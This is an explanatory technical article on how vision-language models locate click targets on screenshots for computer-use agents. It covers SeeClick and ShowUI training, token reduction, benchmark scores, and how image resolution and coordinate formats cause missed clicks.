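# Screenshot-based GUI grounding: how vision-language models find where to click, and how their errors add up over long tasks

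## What GUI grounding is

GUI grounding is the task of finding the place on a screen that an instruction refers to. A graphical user interface (GUI) is the visible part of a program, such as its buttons, menus, icons and text fields. A grounding model receives a screenshot and a short description, for example "the Save button", and returns the point to click. A model that reads a screen well may still lack this skill.

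GUI grounding matters for computer-use agents, which are programs that carry out a user's request by operating ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard or by touch. Many of them run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) warned in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* that one grounding error can leave an agent stuck and make the whole task fail. How far people can rely on these agents depends on how often that happens and how the errors add up when a task takes many clicks.

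### One task, step by step

Suppose a budget spreadsheet is open and the user types, "Raise the March rent by 50 and save the file." The agent's software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the request. The model selects the cell that holds the March rent, which shows 900, as the first thing to click. It then outputs a point for the click, say 412 pixels from the left edge and 318 from the top, and the software moves the pointer there and clicks.

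A new screenshot shows a frame around the cell. The model decides to type 950 and press Enter, which doesn't require a location because the keystrokes go to the framed cell. The next screenshot shows the new figure in place, so the model decides to click the Save icon, finds it and clicks. A dialog appears with a choice about whether to keep the file's current format, and the model again decides what to click, finds it and clicks. When the dialog disappears, the model outputs a stop signal. Three of the four actions needed grounding.

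*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop in general terms. At each step, the agent observes part of the computer's state and chooses an action based on that observation and the user's instruction. It continues until it fulfills the instruction or reaches a step limit. A screenshot may show only the program in the foreground, not the processes running behind it. The agent in the example sees the dialog close, but it can only infer that the file was saved to disk.

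In each turn of the loop, the planner decides what to do next and the grounder finds where on the screen to do it. Gou and colleagues used a separate model for each job. A general-purpose model writes the next step in words, and a specialised model, UGround, turns the words into coordinates. The agents in *JarvisGUI* (2026), a study of tasks that span several devices, divide the work in a similar way. In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single model to do both. The distinction is still useful for a single model, because planning errors and grounding errors need different fixes.

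### A definition, and what it leaves out

*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines grounding in terms of a screenshot *s*, a text description *x* of one element, and that element's location *y*, which is either a point or a rectangle. The model computes p(y|s,x), the probability of a location given the screenshot and the description, and answers with a likely *y*. The formula includes neither the user's overall request nor the history of earlier steps.

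Many different descriptions *x* can go with the same *y*. Gou and colleagues sort descriptions into visual ones ("the floppy-disk icon"), positional ones ("the second icon from the left") and functional ones ("save the workbook"), and people mix them freely. Wording still affects whether a model finds the right element. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 564 screen elements in four equivalent ways. The share of elements that the model Qwen3-VL-4B found under at least one wording was 17.4 percentage points higher than the share it found under all four. The paper's own model, trained to write descriptions as well as follow them, narrowed the gap to 14.8 points.

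Reading, planning and choosing an action type are easy to confuse with grounding, but the spreadsheet task shows how each can fail alone. If the model misreads 900 as 800 and types 850 in the right cell, its plan and actions are sound but its *reading* is wrong. If it enters 950 correctly, then clicks the centre of the Close button before saving, its *planning* is wrong. If it right-clicks the rent cell instead of left-clicking it, a menu opens because the *action type* is wrong. Grounding fails when the model reads the table correctly and chooses to left-click the March rent, but the click lands one row too low, on the electricity bill.

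A model can read a screen well and still fail to locate the elements on it. Qin and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, a leading general-purpose model of 2024, scored 82.3 on ScreenQA-short, which asks questions about the content of phone screens, but only 18.3% on ScreenSpot, which tests finding elements. The two tests use different screens, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is far too large to come from the choice of screens alone. Training can close this gap. UI-TARS-7B, which had trained on many element descriptions paired with coordinates, scored 87.7 on ScreenQA-short and 89.5% on ScreenSpot.

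A model can also be good at choosing the type of action but poor at locating it on the screen, or the reverse. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) scores the two separately on AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks. Gemini 3 Flash matched the recorded action type 83.3% of the time but had a grounding score of only 36.9%, while a smaller model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, scored 42.2% for type and 66.4% for grounding. The models in this test received only the overall goal of each task, so some of the clicks counted as misplaced will have landed on the button the model had chosen, but that button was the wrong one.

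Definitions of grounding also vary. *Towards GUI Agents* (2026) includes the action type. The model must output "click", "hover" or "type" along with a rectangle, and a correct rectangle with the wrong action type scores zero. From here on, grounding means predicting the location only.

### Instructions for a step and instructions for a task

A low-level instruction such as "Click Save" names one action on the current screen, while a high-level instruction such as "Submit the report" names a result that may require going through a File menu, a sharing panel and a list of recipients. High-level instructions therefore require planning as well as grounding. If a model given only a high-level instruction clicks the wrong menu, an observer cannot tell whether it chose the wrong menu or aimed for the right one and missed.

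*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop et al., 2024) introduced AndroidControl, a dataset of 15,283 tasks that annotators carried out on Android phones. Each annotator first wrote down the goal, such as adding an alarm for Saturday mornings at 6am, and then, before every action, wrote a short note describing it, such as "set the hours to 6". Researchers can therefore compare a model's performance on the same recorded steps with the note and with the goal alone.

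On tasks similar to its training data, the agent in *GUI-JEPA* (2026) got 84.1% of steps right with low-level instructions and 61.0% with high-level ones. The agent picks its target from a list of candidate elements and does not have to produce a point on the screen, so it lost those 23 points because it didn't know the next step, not because of inaccurate clicking.

But low-level instructions do not remove every other source of error. In the *T2T Technical Report* (2026), a model working from such instructions chose the right action type on 91.8% of steps and got the whole step right on 80.4%. The 11-point gap includes wrong text and scrolls in the wrong direction as well as clicks in the wrong place.

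You also can't tell from the wording alone whether an instruction needs one click or a plan. Gou and colleagues cite a ScreenSpot item that reads "set an alarm for 7:40", which sounds like a task but takes only one click because the screenshot shows a clock app with a list of inactive alarms. On a different screen, the same instruction would require a plan.

### How the model receives a screenshot

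A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, so a screenshot must also be converted into tokens. Software resizes the image if necessary and cuts it into small squares called patches, often 14 pixels on a side. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that represents its contents and, because the encoder compares patches with one another, some of its surroundings. A connecting layer converts these lists into visual tokens, which the language model can process alongside the tokens of the instruction. Some designs merge neighbouring patches, so one visual token covers a larger square.

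UGround accepts square screenshots of up to 1,344 by 1,344 pixels. It divides them into 36 slices, encodes each slice separately, and adds a special token at the end of each row of slices so that the language model can recover the image's shape. With 14-pixel patches, a full-size screenshot contains 9,216 patches, and a toolbar icon 20 pixels wide touches only a handful of them. According to *GoClick* (2026), a main difference between GUI grounding and finding objects in photographs is that targets on a screen take up less of the image and many of them look alike.

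The model gives the click location as text. Cheng and colleagues asked their model where to click to view a certain album, and the correct output was the string "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning 49% of the way across the screen and 40% of the way down. The model generates those digits one token at a time, as it would a word. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, the surrounding software turns them into a tap at pixel 529 across and 960 down. Other systems write coordinates differently. UGround gives plain pixel numbers, while the prompt for Qwen3-VL in *JarvisGUI* lists every screen as 1,000 by 1,000, whatever its true size. Software that assumes the wrong convention will misplace nearly every click, however good the model is.

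### From text descriptions to pixels

Many earlier agents worked from text instead of screenshots. They read a web page's HTML or the accessibility tree, which is a text description of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser keeps for screen readers and similar aids. They then named the element to act on. Of the 87 agents that Sager and colleagues reviewed, 35 used only text, though by 2024 images had become the most common input.

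One reason for the change was the length of HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that a single field of a complex form can take more than 100 lines of HTML, and Gou and colleagues cite a finding that HTML can use up to ten times as many tokens as a picture of the same page. The accessibility tree largely solves that problem, since it needs only a few lines for the same field, but it depends on developers to fill it in. *Screen Recognition* (2021) found that apps did not provide this information consistently on any platform. Cheng and colleagues point out that on iOS and desktop systems, an agent often cannot get structured text at all.

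Many elements still lack descriptions. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined the accessibility trees in about half of AndroidControl. Of the elements that needed a description because they showed no text of their own, 43% had none. Among input controls such as text fields and switches, the figure was 73%, or 69% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a description. The true shortfall is somewhat smaller, because the trees don't distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones. If an agent chooses from a list of elements, a missing description can make an element impossible to select. Li and colleagues' own agent read trees of around 200 elements per screen and, to keep the input short, dropped those without text, except switches and editable fields. The agent could not select an unlabelled icon button because the button was no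 longer in its list.

A screenshot has no such gaps, because it shows what a human user would see, but the model must find a point on the screen instead of picking an element from a list. A list of 200 elements gives the model 200 possible answers, all of them real elements. A phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels gives it about 2.6 million, many of which lie between two buttons or on the wrong one. Text-based agents could also choose the wrong element, but a screenshot-based agent can choose the right one and still miss it. Some current agents use both sources. *Building Browser Agents* favours combining them, and *GUI-JEPA* takes its short list of candidates from the tree but also uses the screenshot.

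### Three measures of success

Research on these agents relies mainly on three measures.

- Box accuracy, which Cheng and colleagues call click accuracy, is the share of predicted points that fall inside the annotated rectangle of the target element.
- Step success rate is the share of single steps at which the predicted action matches an accepted one, which in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) means the right action type and also the right place, text or scroll direction.
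- Task success rate is the share of whole tasks that end in the required state, the measure that *Learning with Challenges* (2026) gives for AndroidWorld, a test in which agents operate live Android apps.

The same model can score very differently on box accuracy, step success and task completion. *Imagine to Act* (Ning, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the easier track of a cleaned-up version of AndroidControl, where it scored 95.3% on box accuracy and 76.0% on step success. On AndroidWorld, with one attempt per task, it completed 39.4% of the tasks. The two tests use different tasks, so the completion rate can't be calculated from the other two figures.

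## How SeeClick and ShowUI turn a screenshot into a click

SeeClick and ShowUI, both from 2024, are early models that operate software from screenshots alone. Each started as a general vision-language model that was poor at finding buttons, and improved by training on examples that pair a description with a location. Cheng and colleagues built SeeClick on the idea that better grounding makes a better agent. Later that year, Lin, Li and colleagues introduced ShowUI, which scored higher than SeeClick at about a fifth of the size. They changed how the model handles the screenshot and which examples it learns from.

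### How SeeClick receives the screen

SeeClick starts from Qwen-VL, a model with 9.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model processes an image. Software first resizes every image to 448 by 448 pixels. The vision encoder then divides it into a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patches, each 14 pixels wide and 14 pixels high. The connecting layer compresses these to 256 visual tokens. Each token can draw on any part of the image, so none corresponds to a fixed square of the screen. The layer adds position information to limit how much detail about location is lost.

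Desktop screens lose a lot of detail this way. Resizing a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen to that format divides its width by more than four and its height by 2.4. A toolbar icon 20 pixels square shrinks to about 5 by 8 pixels, smaller than a single patch. If the screen were divided evenly among the 256 tokens, each would cover 90 by 90 pixels, enough room for 16 such icons.

Bai and colleagues had trained Qwen-VL to locate objects in photographs, but the skill hardly carried over to screenshots. On ScreenSpot, Cheng and colleagues' test of phone, desktop and web screens, only 5.2% of Qwen-VL's predicted points fell inside the target element.

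### Coordinates as ordinary text

SeeClick writes a click as text, such as "click (0.49, 0.40)", using digits and punctuation that the language model already knows. Several earlier models instead divided the image into 1,000 strips along each axis and represented the strips with 1,000 new tokens, p0 to p999. Each coordinate then takes one token, whereas ordinary text needs several.

The drawback is that the new tokens start without any meaning. In an example from *Hi-Token* (2026), the tokens for 323 and 350 are independent although the two positions are close, so the model has to learn from examples that they are near each other. A model that writes coordinates digit by digit uses the same first two tokens for every number from 470 to 479, so an example at 472 also teaches it something about 478. *Hi-Token* gets this benefit from special digit tokens, with a separate set for each axis. Ordinary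 digits should provide much of the same benefit in any model that splits numbers into single digits.

The measured difference in accuracy is small. *Shikra* (2023) trained the same model both ways to locate objects in photographs, and plain numbers did better on all eight sets of test questions, by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points. In *Grounding Everything in Tokens for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the two formats scored within 0.6 points of each other on three tests. Convenience may matter more. *Shikra* notes that plain numbers require no change to the vocabulary and allow any number of decimal places, but make the output longer.

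SeeClick writes each click coordinate to two decimal places, as a fraction of the screen's width or height, so its clicks can only land at steps of 1%. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, one step is about 19 pixels. An icon 16 pixels wide can therefore fall between two steps, where the model can't click it.

To train the model, Cheng and colleagues give it a screenshot and ask where to click for a certain instruction. They then score its output against the correct string with the cross-entropy loss:

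L = −Σ log p(wₜ | s, x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

*s* and *x* are again the screenshot and the description, and *wₜ* is token number *t* of the correct answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the correct one. A correct digit with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.51 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss.

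This loss doesn't directly measure distance. Suppose the correct horizontal position is 0.49 and the model gives the final 9 a probability of 0.6. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.4 goes to 8, which would put the click 1% of the screen's width away, or to 1, which would put it 8% away. Although 0.48 and 0.50 are equally close to 0.49, 0.50 differs from it in both decimal digits. The loss also penalises 0.48 even if a click there would hit the correct button, because the training answer is the button's centre. The model can still learn which numbers are close together, but only indirectly, from many examples.

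Some training examples ask for the rectangle around an element instead of a point. Points worked slightly better in early trials, so Cheng and colleagues used about five times as many examples with points. They attributed the better results to the varying sizes of elements.

### A million examples from web pages and phones

Labelling screenshots by hand is slow, so Cheng and colleagues used descriptions already present in web pages. They took about 300,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and searched each page's HTML for two kinds of element. Some elements display text, such as a "Contact us" link, and that text serves as the description. Others have a "title" attribute, which holds the short text that appears when the mouse rests on them. For example, a picture of a bin might have the title "Delete message". The title and the element's position on the page form a training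 pair for an icon that shows no words.

The method has the same weakness as the accessibility tree. It depends on what developers wrote, so an icon with no title text never enters the training data.

For phones, SeeClick used an existing dataset of about 100,000 descriptions of 40,000 screen elements, built to train models to describe a given element. SeeClick reversed the task, so that a description such as "play music" became the instruction and the play button became the answer. It also added elements from RICO, an older collection of Android screens.

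SeeClick also trained on the reverse task, in which the model receives a point or rectangle and names what is there. About 150,000 of the million training examples are of this kind, while roughly 655,000 train the model to give a location. Most of the reverse examples come from the web pages, where the same pair of text and position can be used for both tasks. The rest of the training set is 48,000 summaries of phone screens and, to preserve the model's other abilities, 145,000 general examples about ordinary images.

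None of SeeClick's grounding examples came from desktop programs, yet it found 72.2% of the text elements on ScreenSpot's desktop screens, compared with 55.7% on web pages. Some of its skill clearly transferred to desktops, and the phone data may have helped, because *OS-ATLAS* (2024) found that a model trained only on web data generalised poorly to other platforms. Icons were much harder for SeeClick, which found 52.0% of them on phones, 32.5% on web pages and 30.0% on desktops.

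### What the training did for SeeClick

SeeClick scored 53.4% overall on ScreenSpot, compared with 5.2% for Qwen-VL. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, scored 16.2%, and CogAgent, a GUI model with nearly twice as many parameters as SeeClick, scored 47.4%. Faulty labels in the test explain little of what SeeClick missed, since the *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) lists its score on ScreenSpot-V2, a corrected version, as 55.1%.

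Most of SeeClick's wrong clicks landed close to the target. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model recognised the element but could not place the point precisely enough. That fits with the small input image, although on a crowded toolbar a click 20 pixels away may also mean the model chose the neighbouring icon.

The team then tested whether better grounding made a better agent. They fine-tuned (trained further) both SeeClick and Qwen-VL on the same examples from three sets of tasks, so any difference between the two models should come from SeeClick's earlier training on a million examples. At each step, the agent received the user's request, the current screenshot and a text list of its last four actions.

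SeeClick did better on all three sets. On MiniWob, a collection of small web exercises that run live in a browser, it completed 67.0% of tasks, compared with 48.4% for Qwen-VL. On AITW, a set of recorded phone tasks, the share of correct actions rose from 54.3% to 59.3%. The gain was larger for clicks alone, from 57.4% to 66.4%, as one would expect if the improvement came from better grounding.

Training a model heavily on one skill can evidently make it worse at others. Success on MiniWob's "click-button" task rose from 42% to 96%, but it fell from 100% to 10% on "find-word" and from 100% to 68% on "identify-shape".

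### Right action, wrong place

The third set, Mind2Web, has more than 2,000 recorded tasks on 137 real websites. It includes separate test sets for new tasks on familiar websites, unfamiliar websites, and unfamiliar subject areas. SeeClick's step success rates on these test sets were 25.5%, 16.4% and 20.8%, compared with 13.3%, 9.2% and 12.0% for Qwen-VL.

Mind2Web also scores the two parts of an action separately. Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the predicted point falls on the recorded target, and operation F1 measures how well the predicted action type and any typed text match the recording. On new tasks, SeeClick usually chose the right kind of action (operation F1 of 87.0) but pointed to the wrong place at most steps (element accuracy of 28.3%).

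Choosing the right element is harder than choosing the right action, because Mind2Web has only three action types (click, type and select), while a web page has many places to click. Besides grounding errors, low element accuracy can also reflect wrong decisions about what to click, because an agent that knows only the overall goal may choose the wrong button.

Qwen-VL had an element accuracy of 15.9% and an operation F1 of 86.7. SeeClick's extra training raised element accuracy by 12.4 points but operation F1 by only 0.3. If the training had mainly improved the model's understanding of tasks, one would expect its choice of action to improve noticeably as well.

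Even so, SeeClick trailed the best text-based agents of its day. MindAct, which selects an element from a list drawn from the page's HTML, reached an element accuracy of 55.1% and a step success rate of 52.0% on new tasks. SeeClick also had help that an agent in real use would lack. Mind2Web's screenshots show whole pages, some of them 12,000 pixels long, so Cheng and colleagues cropped them to sections of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels that contained the target, and the agent never had to scroll to find it.

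### Does better grounding cause better agents?

Cheng and colleagues also tested several checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, on ScreenSpot and the three sets of agent tasks. Checkpoints with higher grounding scores also did better on the agent tasks, and the team concluded that better grounding is key to better performance.

Within one training run, a correlation of this kind shows that the grounding score is a useful guide to how well the model will work as an agent, but it can't show that better grounding causes the improvement. A later checkpoint has also been trained on more screenshots, with more practice at reading the text on them, summarising phone screens and writing answers in the required format, and any of these could help an agent.

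The comparison with Qwen-VL is stronger evidence because it shows that the improvement was in placing clicks. But it too changes the whole training mix at once. A cleaner experiment would train a second model on SeeClick's data with the locations shuffled so that they no longer match the descriptions. The second model would be trained on the same screens and output format but learn no grounding.

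Later work suggests that the benefit has limits. *Breaking the Data Barrier* (2025) compared 11 kinds of preparatory training for GUI agents and found that data on GUI perception improved the agents' performance comparatively little. Training on math problems with images raised success on AndroidWorld by 6.3 points, and training on text-only math raised it by 5.4. The two results could both hold if grounding practice helps most when a model can barely ground at all, as with Qwen-VL, and planning and reasoning matter more once it can.

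### ShowUI: more detail, fewer redundant tokens

ShowUI gives the model a much more detailed image. It builds on the smallest model introduced in *Qwen2-VL* (2024), which has 2 billion parameters and accepts images of different sizes and shapes. The model divides a screenshot of 1,344 by 756 pixels into 96 by 54 patches, or 5,184 in total. It then merges each two-by-two block into one token, which leaves 1,296 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

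That is about five times as many tokens as SeeClick gets from an image, and the amount of computation grows faster than the number of tokens. In the model's self-attention layers, tokens exchange information in pairs, and 1,296 tokens form about 26 times as many pairs as 256 do. Much of this computation is wasted on screenshots, because large areas show only a plain background. Lin and colleagues therefore developed UI-guided token selection, which finds those areas and skips part of them.

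The first stage groups squares that look alike:

1. The software treats each square of the screenshot as a group of its own.
2. It compares the colours of each square with those of its neighbours to the right and below.
3. If the difference is smaller than a set threshold, it joins the two groups to which the squares belong.

The software tracks the groups with Union-Find, a standard method that gives each group one representative member. It joins two groups by linking one representative to the other, so it never has to relabel all the members. A white margin becomes one large group, while a square that contains part of an icon usually remains alone. A Google search page went from 1,296 squares to 291 groups, but a page full of text in the editor Overleaf still had 986 groups.

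In the second stage, the model skips a random portion of the tokens during training in every group that has more than one. It always keeps a token that forms a group by itself. The method applies only to every other layer, so tokens that bypass one layer are available again in the next. The remaining tokens keep their original position information, so a token from row 20, column 30 keeps that position even when its neighbours are skipped.

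The grouping relies on colour alone and needs no extra training. It does not use the instruction, so it treats a blank area the same way whatever the user asks for.

### Why merging fails and skipping works

A more obvious way to save tokens is to average each group into a single token. Lin and colleagues tried this too, and compared it with skipping tokens at random and with skipping them by group. The table gives the scores on ScreenSpot.

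| Method | Average tokens per layer | Score when applied in training only | Score when also applied in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 1,344 | 70.8% | – |
| Merging each group | 853 | 42.3% | 34.7% |
| Skipping at random | 942 | 65.3% | 56.2% |
| Skipping within groups | 947 | 70.4% | 64.9% |

Merging tokens lowered the score by 28.5 points, while skipping tokens within groups lowered it by 0.4 and made training 1.5 times as fast. Merging does worse because it loses position information. To output "0.49" for a Save button, the model has to know how far across the screen the button is. If the button has a wide white margin to its left, merging turns that margin into one token with no definite position and moves the tokens after it up in the sequence. The button's token still contains a picture of the button, but its place in the sequence now depends on how much of the screen was blank.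 The model can probably still tell that there is a Save button, but it no longer has the information it needs to locate it.

Merging also left fewer tokens than the other methods, but this was not the main cause of its lower score. In another experiment, ShowUI skipped as many tokens as its method allows, leaving an average of only 762, fewer than after merging, and still scored 64.5%. Even random skipping, which can discard part of an icon, beat merging by 23 points because it kept the tokens' positions intact.

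The choice of layers in which to skip tokens also mattered. Skipping in all 28 layers gave 65.7%, and skipping in only the first or the last 14 gave about 68%. Skipping in every other layer gave 70.5%, probably because the model then processes the complete screen again after each reduced layer.

The saving applies mainly to training. When Lin and colleagues also skipped tokens when running the trained model, the score fell from 70.4% to 64.9%. They call this a slight reduction, but it means ShowUI has to process the full screenshot to reach its best accuracy.

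*FocusUI* (Ouyang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later project that shares two authors with ShowUI, can remove tokens when the model is in use as well. It estimates how relevant each patch is to the instruction, which it learns to do partly from ShowUI's grouping by colour. It keeps the most relevant patches and replaces each unbroken run of discarded ones with a single marker at the position of the last patch in the run. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test with professional software, the full set of tokens gave 40.9%. Keeping half of them and deleting the rest gave 29.2%, while keeping the same half and adding markers gave 42.3%. The 13-point difference therefore comes from the markers, which is further evidence that grounding depends on an intact record of position.

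### Actions, history and several questions at once

ShowUI writes its actions in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. A click might read {"action": "CLICK", "value": "Save", "position": [0.49, 0.40]}. The coordinates are again fractions of the screen's width and height, written as text. SeeClick instead uses a number for each action type, such as 4 for a click and 3 for typing, and had to learn what the numbers meant.

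The JSON format is meant to handle differences between devices. A phone has a Home button and a web page does not, and scrolling has four directions on phones but two on the web. ShowUI's prompt therefore lists the available actions and explains what each one requires. This is intended to let the model use actions that did not occur in training, instead of relying on a fixed, memorised set. The paper's ablation experiments do not remove or change these instructions, so their contribution is unknown.

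ShowUI also uses more history than SeeClick. It interleaves past screenshots with past actions so that the model has both what it did and what happened as a result, which neither kind of history provides alone. The model receives an earlier screenshot, the action it took there, the next screenshot, and so on up to the current screen. To keep the input short, ShowUI includes only two past steps, and it can leave out the old screenshots on websites, where the page often changes little between actions.

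Adding past screenshots to the action history slightly raised ShowUI's score on AITW's phone tasks, from 68.3% to 70.0%, and its step success on Mind2Web's new tasks, from 36.9% to 37.2%. Lin and colleagues suggest that phone tasks benefit more because they often move between apps that look different.

Interleaving also reduces the computation needed to train grounding. A screenshot takes up around 1,300 tokens, while a description or a pair of coordinates often takes fewer than ten. ShowUI's web screenshots contain 26 labelled elements on average, so if each element were a separate training example, the model would have to process the same image about 26 times. ShowUI instead puts many questions about one screenshot into a single example. In the team's tests, the model trained this way improved faster early in training and stayed ahead afterwards.

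### A small and balanced data set

ShowUI was trained on 256,000 examples, about a quarter as many as SeeClick. Lin and colleagues chose examples of what the model still had to learn. They collected 22,000 web screenshots and removed plain text, about 40% of the elements, because the base model could already read well. This left buttons, checkboxes and similar elements. For phones, they used an existing dataset that describes what elements do as well as what they are called.

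ShowUI had only 100 desktop screenshots with 2,000 labelled elements, many with unhelpful names such as "message_ash". It gave GPT-4o the screenshots with the target element marked and asked for three more descriptions of each element, based on its appearance, its position and a user's likely purpose. For a box labelled "visibility" in a weather app, one new description was "Check current fog or mist conditions." This increased the number of descriptions from 2,000 to 8,000.

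In the ablations, the choice of data seemed to matter more than the amount. Lin and colleagues trained their base model on one source at a time and tested its accuracy on ScreenSpot. Training on SeeClick's 270,000 web screenshots gave 65.5%. Training on the 22,000 web screenshots they collected themselves gave 66.6% with plain text elements included and 69.0% without them. The 100 desktop screenshots gave 68.7% with the original labels and 70.9% with the added descriptions.

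The result for those 100 screenshots is surprising because the base model scored only 9.3% without extra training. Qwen2-VL could probably already recognise most of the elements and mainly had to learn how to report their positions in the expected form, since 100 images are too few to teach a model what thousands of icons look like. The same may be partly true of Qwen-VL, in which case SeeClick's jump from 5.2% to 53.4% overstates how much the model learned about screens.

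Balancing the data sources also raised the score, from 71.2% to 74.9%. In the data's natural proportions, phone and web examples far outnumbered the 100 desktop screenshots, so the team gave each source an equal chance of appearing in training. The score rose by 7.6 points on desktop icons and 6.5 on desktop text.

### ShowUI's results

ShowUI reached 75.1% on ScreenSpot when examples of multi-step tasks were added to its grounding data. That was 21.7 points higher than SeeClick and slightly higher than UGround, which scored 73.3% with more than three times as many parameters as ShowUI. ShowUI was less accurate on icons than on text on every kind of device. On desktops, for example, it scored 61.1% on icons and 76.3% on text. Some of its errors came from instructions that fitted more than one element.

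On Mind2Web, ShowUI's step success rates were 37.2%, 35.1% and 35.2%, well above SeeClick's. The next table adds the two base models. All four models were fine-tuned on Mind2Web's training examples.

| Model | Element accuracy, new tasks | Operation F1, new tasks | Step success, new tasks | Step success, new websites | Step success, new subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 15.9% | 86.7 | 13.3% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
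| SeeClick | 28.3% | 87.0 | 25.5% | 16.4% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 37.7% | 86.4 | 33.2% | 27.6% | 30.7% |
| ShowUI | 39.9% | 88.6 | 37.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |

Much of ShowUI's lead over SeeClick comes from its base model. On new tasks, Qwen2-VL-2B without ShowUI's improvements scored 7.7 points higher than SeeClick. The improvements added another 4.0 points on new tasks and 7.5 on unfamiliar websites. Element accuracy more than doubles from Qwen-VL to ShowUI while operation F1 hardly changes, so almost all the progress on new tasks was in choosing and hitting the right element.

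ShowUI scored 71.5% on MiniWob, a live environment, after fine-tuning on it, but only 27.1% without that fine-tuning. Fine-tuned Qwen-VL scored 48.4%. ShowUI's low score came despite MiniWob's very simple pages. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the training data, which consists of recordings where every screenshot follows from a correct earlier action. A live agent that clicks the wrong thing arrives at a screen that no recording contains, and it has never learned what to do there. They conclude that agents also need to train in live environments.

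This can only be part of the explanation. Without fine-tuning, ShowUI's scores also fell sharply on tests that use recordings, from 70.0% to 35.9% on AITW and from 37.2% to 18.6% on Mind2Web's new tasks. In those tests, the agent gets the correct next screenshot whatever it does, so its mistakes can't lead it to unfamiliar screens. A large part of the loss must therefore come from unfamiliar apps, pages and tasks. The fall on MiniWob was somewhat steeper, to 38% of the fine-tuned score instead of about half, so the effect that Lin and colleagues describe may also contribute. But MiniWob measures success on whole tasks, some of which take several steps, while the other two tests measure single steps. Its score would be expected to fall more steeply even if the agent did no worse on each step than in the other tests.

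SeeClick scored 53.4% on the original ScreenSpot, and ShowUI scored 75.1%. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) has since reported 91.1%, and *Seg2Click* (2026) has reported 92.06%.

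## Image resolution and other ways to output a location

A click can miss because the image the model received was too coarse or because the coordinates it writes are too coarse. Both problems get worse on larger screens. Some researchers give the model a larger image or a second, closer look, and others replace written coordinates with another form of output.

### A small icon on a 4K screen

SeeClick resizes screenshots to 448 by 448 pixels. At that size, an icon 24 pixels square on a 4K screen (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) becomes 2.8 pixels wide and 5 pixels high. The model has to distinguish the icon from its neighbours using about 14 pixels, while a single patch contains 196.

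Now suppose the model finds the exact centre anyway. With SeeClick's two decimals, the horizontal positions it can write are 38.4 pixels apart on this screen. Rounding therefore moves the click by up to 19.2 pixels to the left or right, but the icon extends only 12 pixels from its centre. If the icon is equally likely to be anywhere on the screen, every rounding error in that range is equally likely too, and the chance of a hit is:

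24 / 38.4 = 62.5%

Vertical rounding causes no misses here, because the steps are 21.6 pixels apart and the error never exceeds 10.8. In general, when the steps are *s* pixels apart, a click hits a target of width *w* with probability *w/s* if *w* is less than *s*, and always hits it otherwise.

A third decimal solves the rounding problem, since the error then stays below 2 pixels. It does nothing about the 14 pixels.

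Today's models accept larger images than SeeClick did, but many still can't take a 4K screenshot at its full 8.3 megapixels (million pixels). According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude 4.6 models accept up to 1.15 megapixels and Claude Opus 4.7 up to 3.75. At 1,280 by 720, the size it recommends for the 4.6 models, a 16-pixel checkbox from a 4K screen is only about 5 pixels wide. Laptop screenshots also have to shrink, and Anthropic reports that those from a 16-inch MacBook Pro go from 3,456 by 2,234 pixels to roughly 1,372 by 887.

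*GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how target size affects eight general-purpose models on 100 examples from ScreenSpot-Pro. It compared each target with the square patch of the image that one visual token covers. Direct clicks hit 7% of the time when the target's side was less than half as long as the patch's, and about 60% of the time when the target was at least as large as the patch.

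Part of that gap comes from differences between the models. Those that accept only small images account for more of the tiny targets, and some of them are also weak for other reasons. Testing a single model at two image sizes isolates the effect of size better. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of the eight, missed a 23-pixel icon called "Chip planner" in all three attempts, then hit it every time after the team enlarged the screenshot by half. GPT-6.1-Sol receives screenshots at full resolution, but each of its tokens covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the icon was smaller than one token even without shrinking.

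### Four ways to write the same point

Models also differ in what their coordinates mean. The table shows one point on a 4K screen in four common conventions, assuming the software resized the screenshot to 1,280 by 720 before sending it.

| Convention | What the model writes | Conversion to screen pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions from 0 to 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | Multiply by 3,840 and 2,160 |
| Grid from 0 to 1,000 | 250, 750 | Divide by 1,000, then multiply by 3,840 and 2,160 |
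| Pixels of the resized image | 320, 540 | Multiply both by 3 |
| Pixels of the original screen | 960, 1620 | None |

If the software treats the grid position 250, 750 as screen pixels, it clicks 710 pixels too far left and 870 pixels too high. The error from a scaling mistake like this grows with the distance from the top left corner. If the software doesn't multiply by 3, a click meant for 30, 30 lands at 10, 10, which may still be on the right button, but a click meant for 3,600, 1,800 lands at 1,200, 600. A developer who tests only a menu in the top left corner might not notice the mistake.

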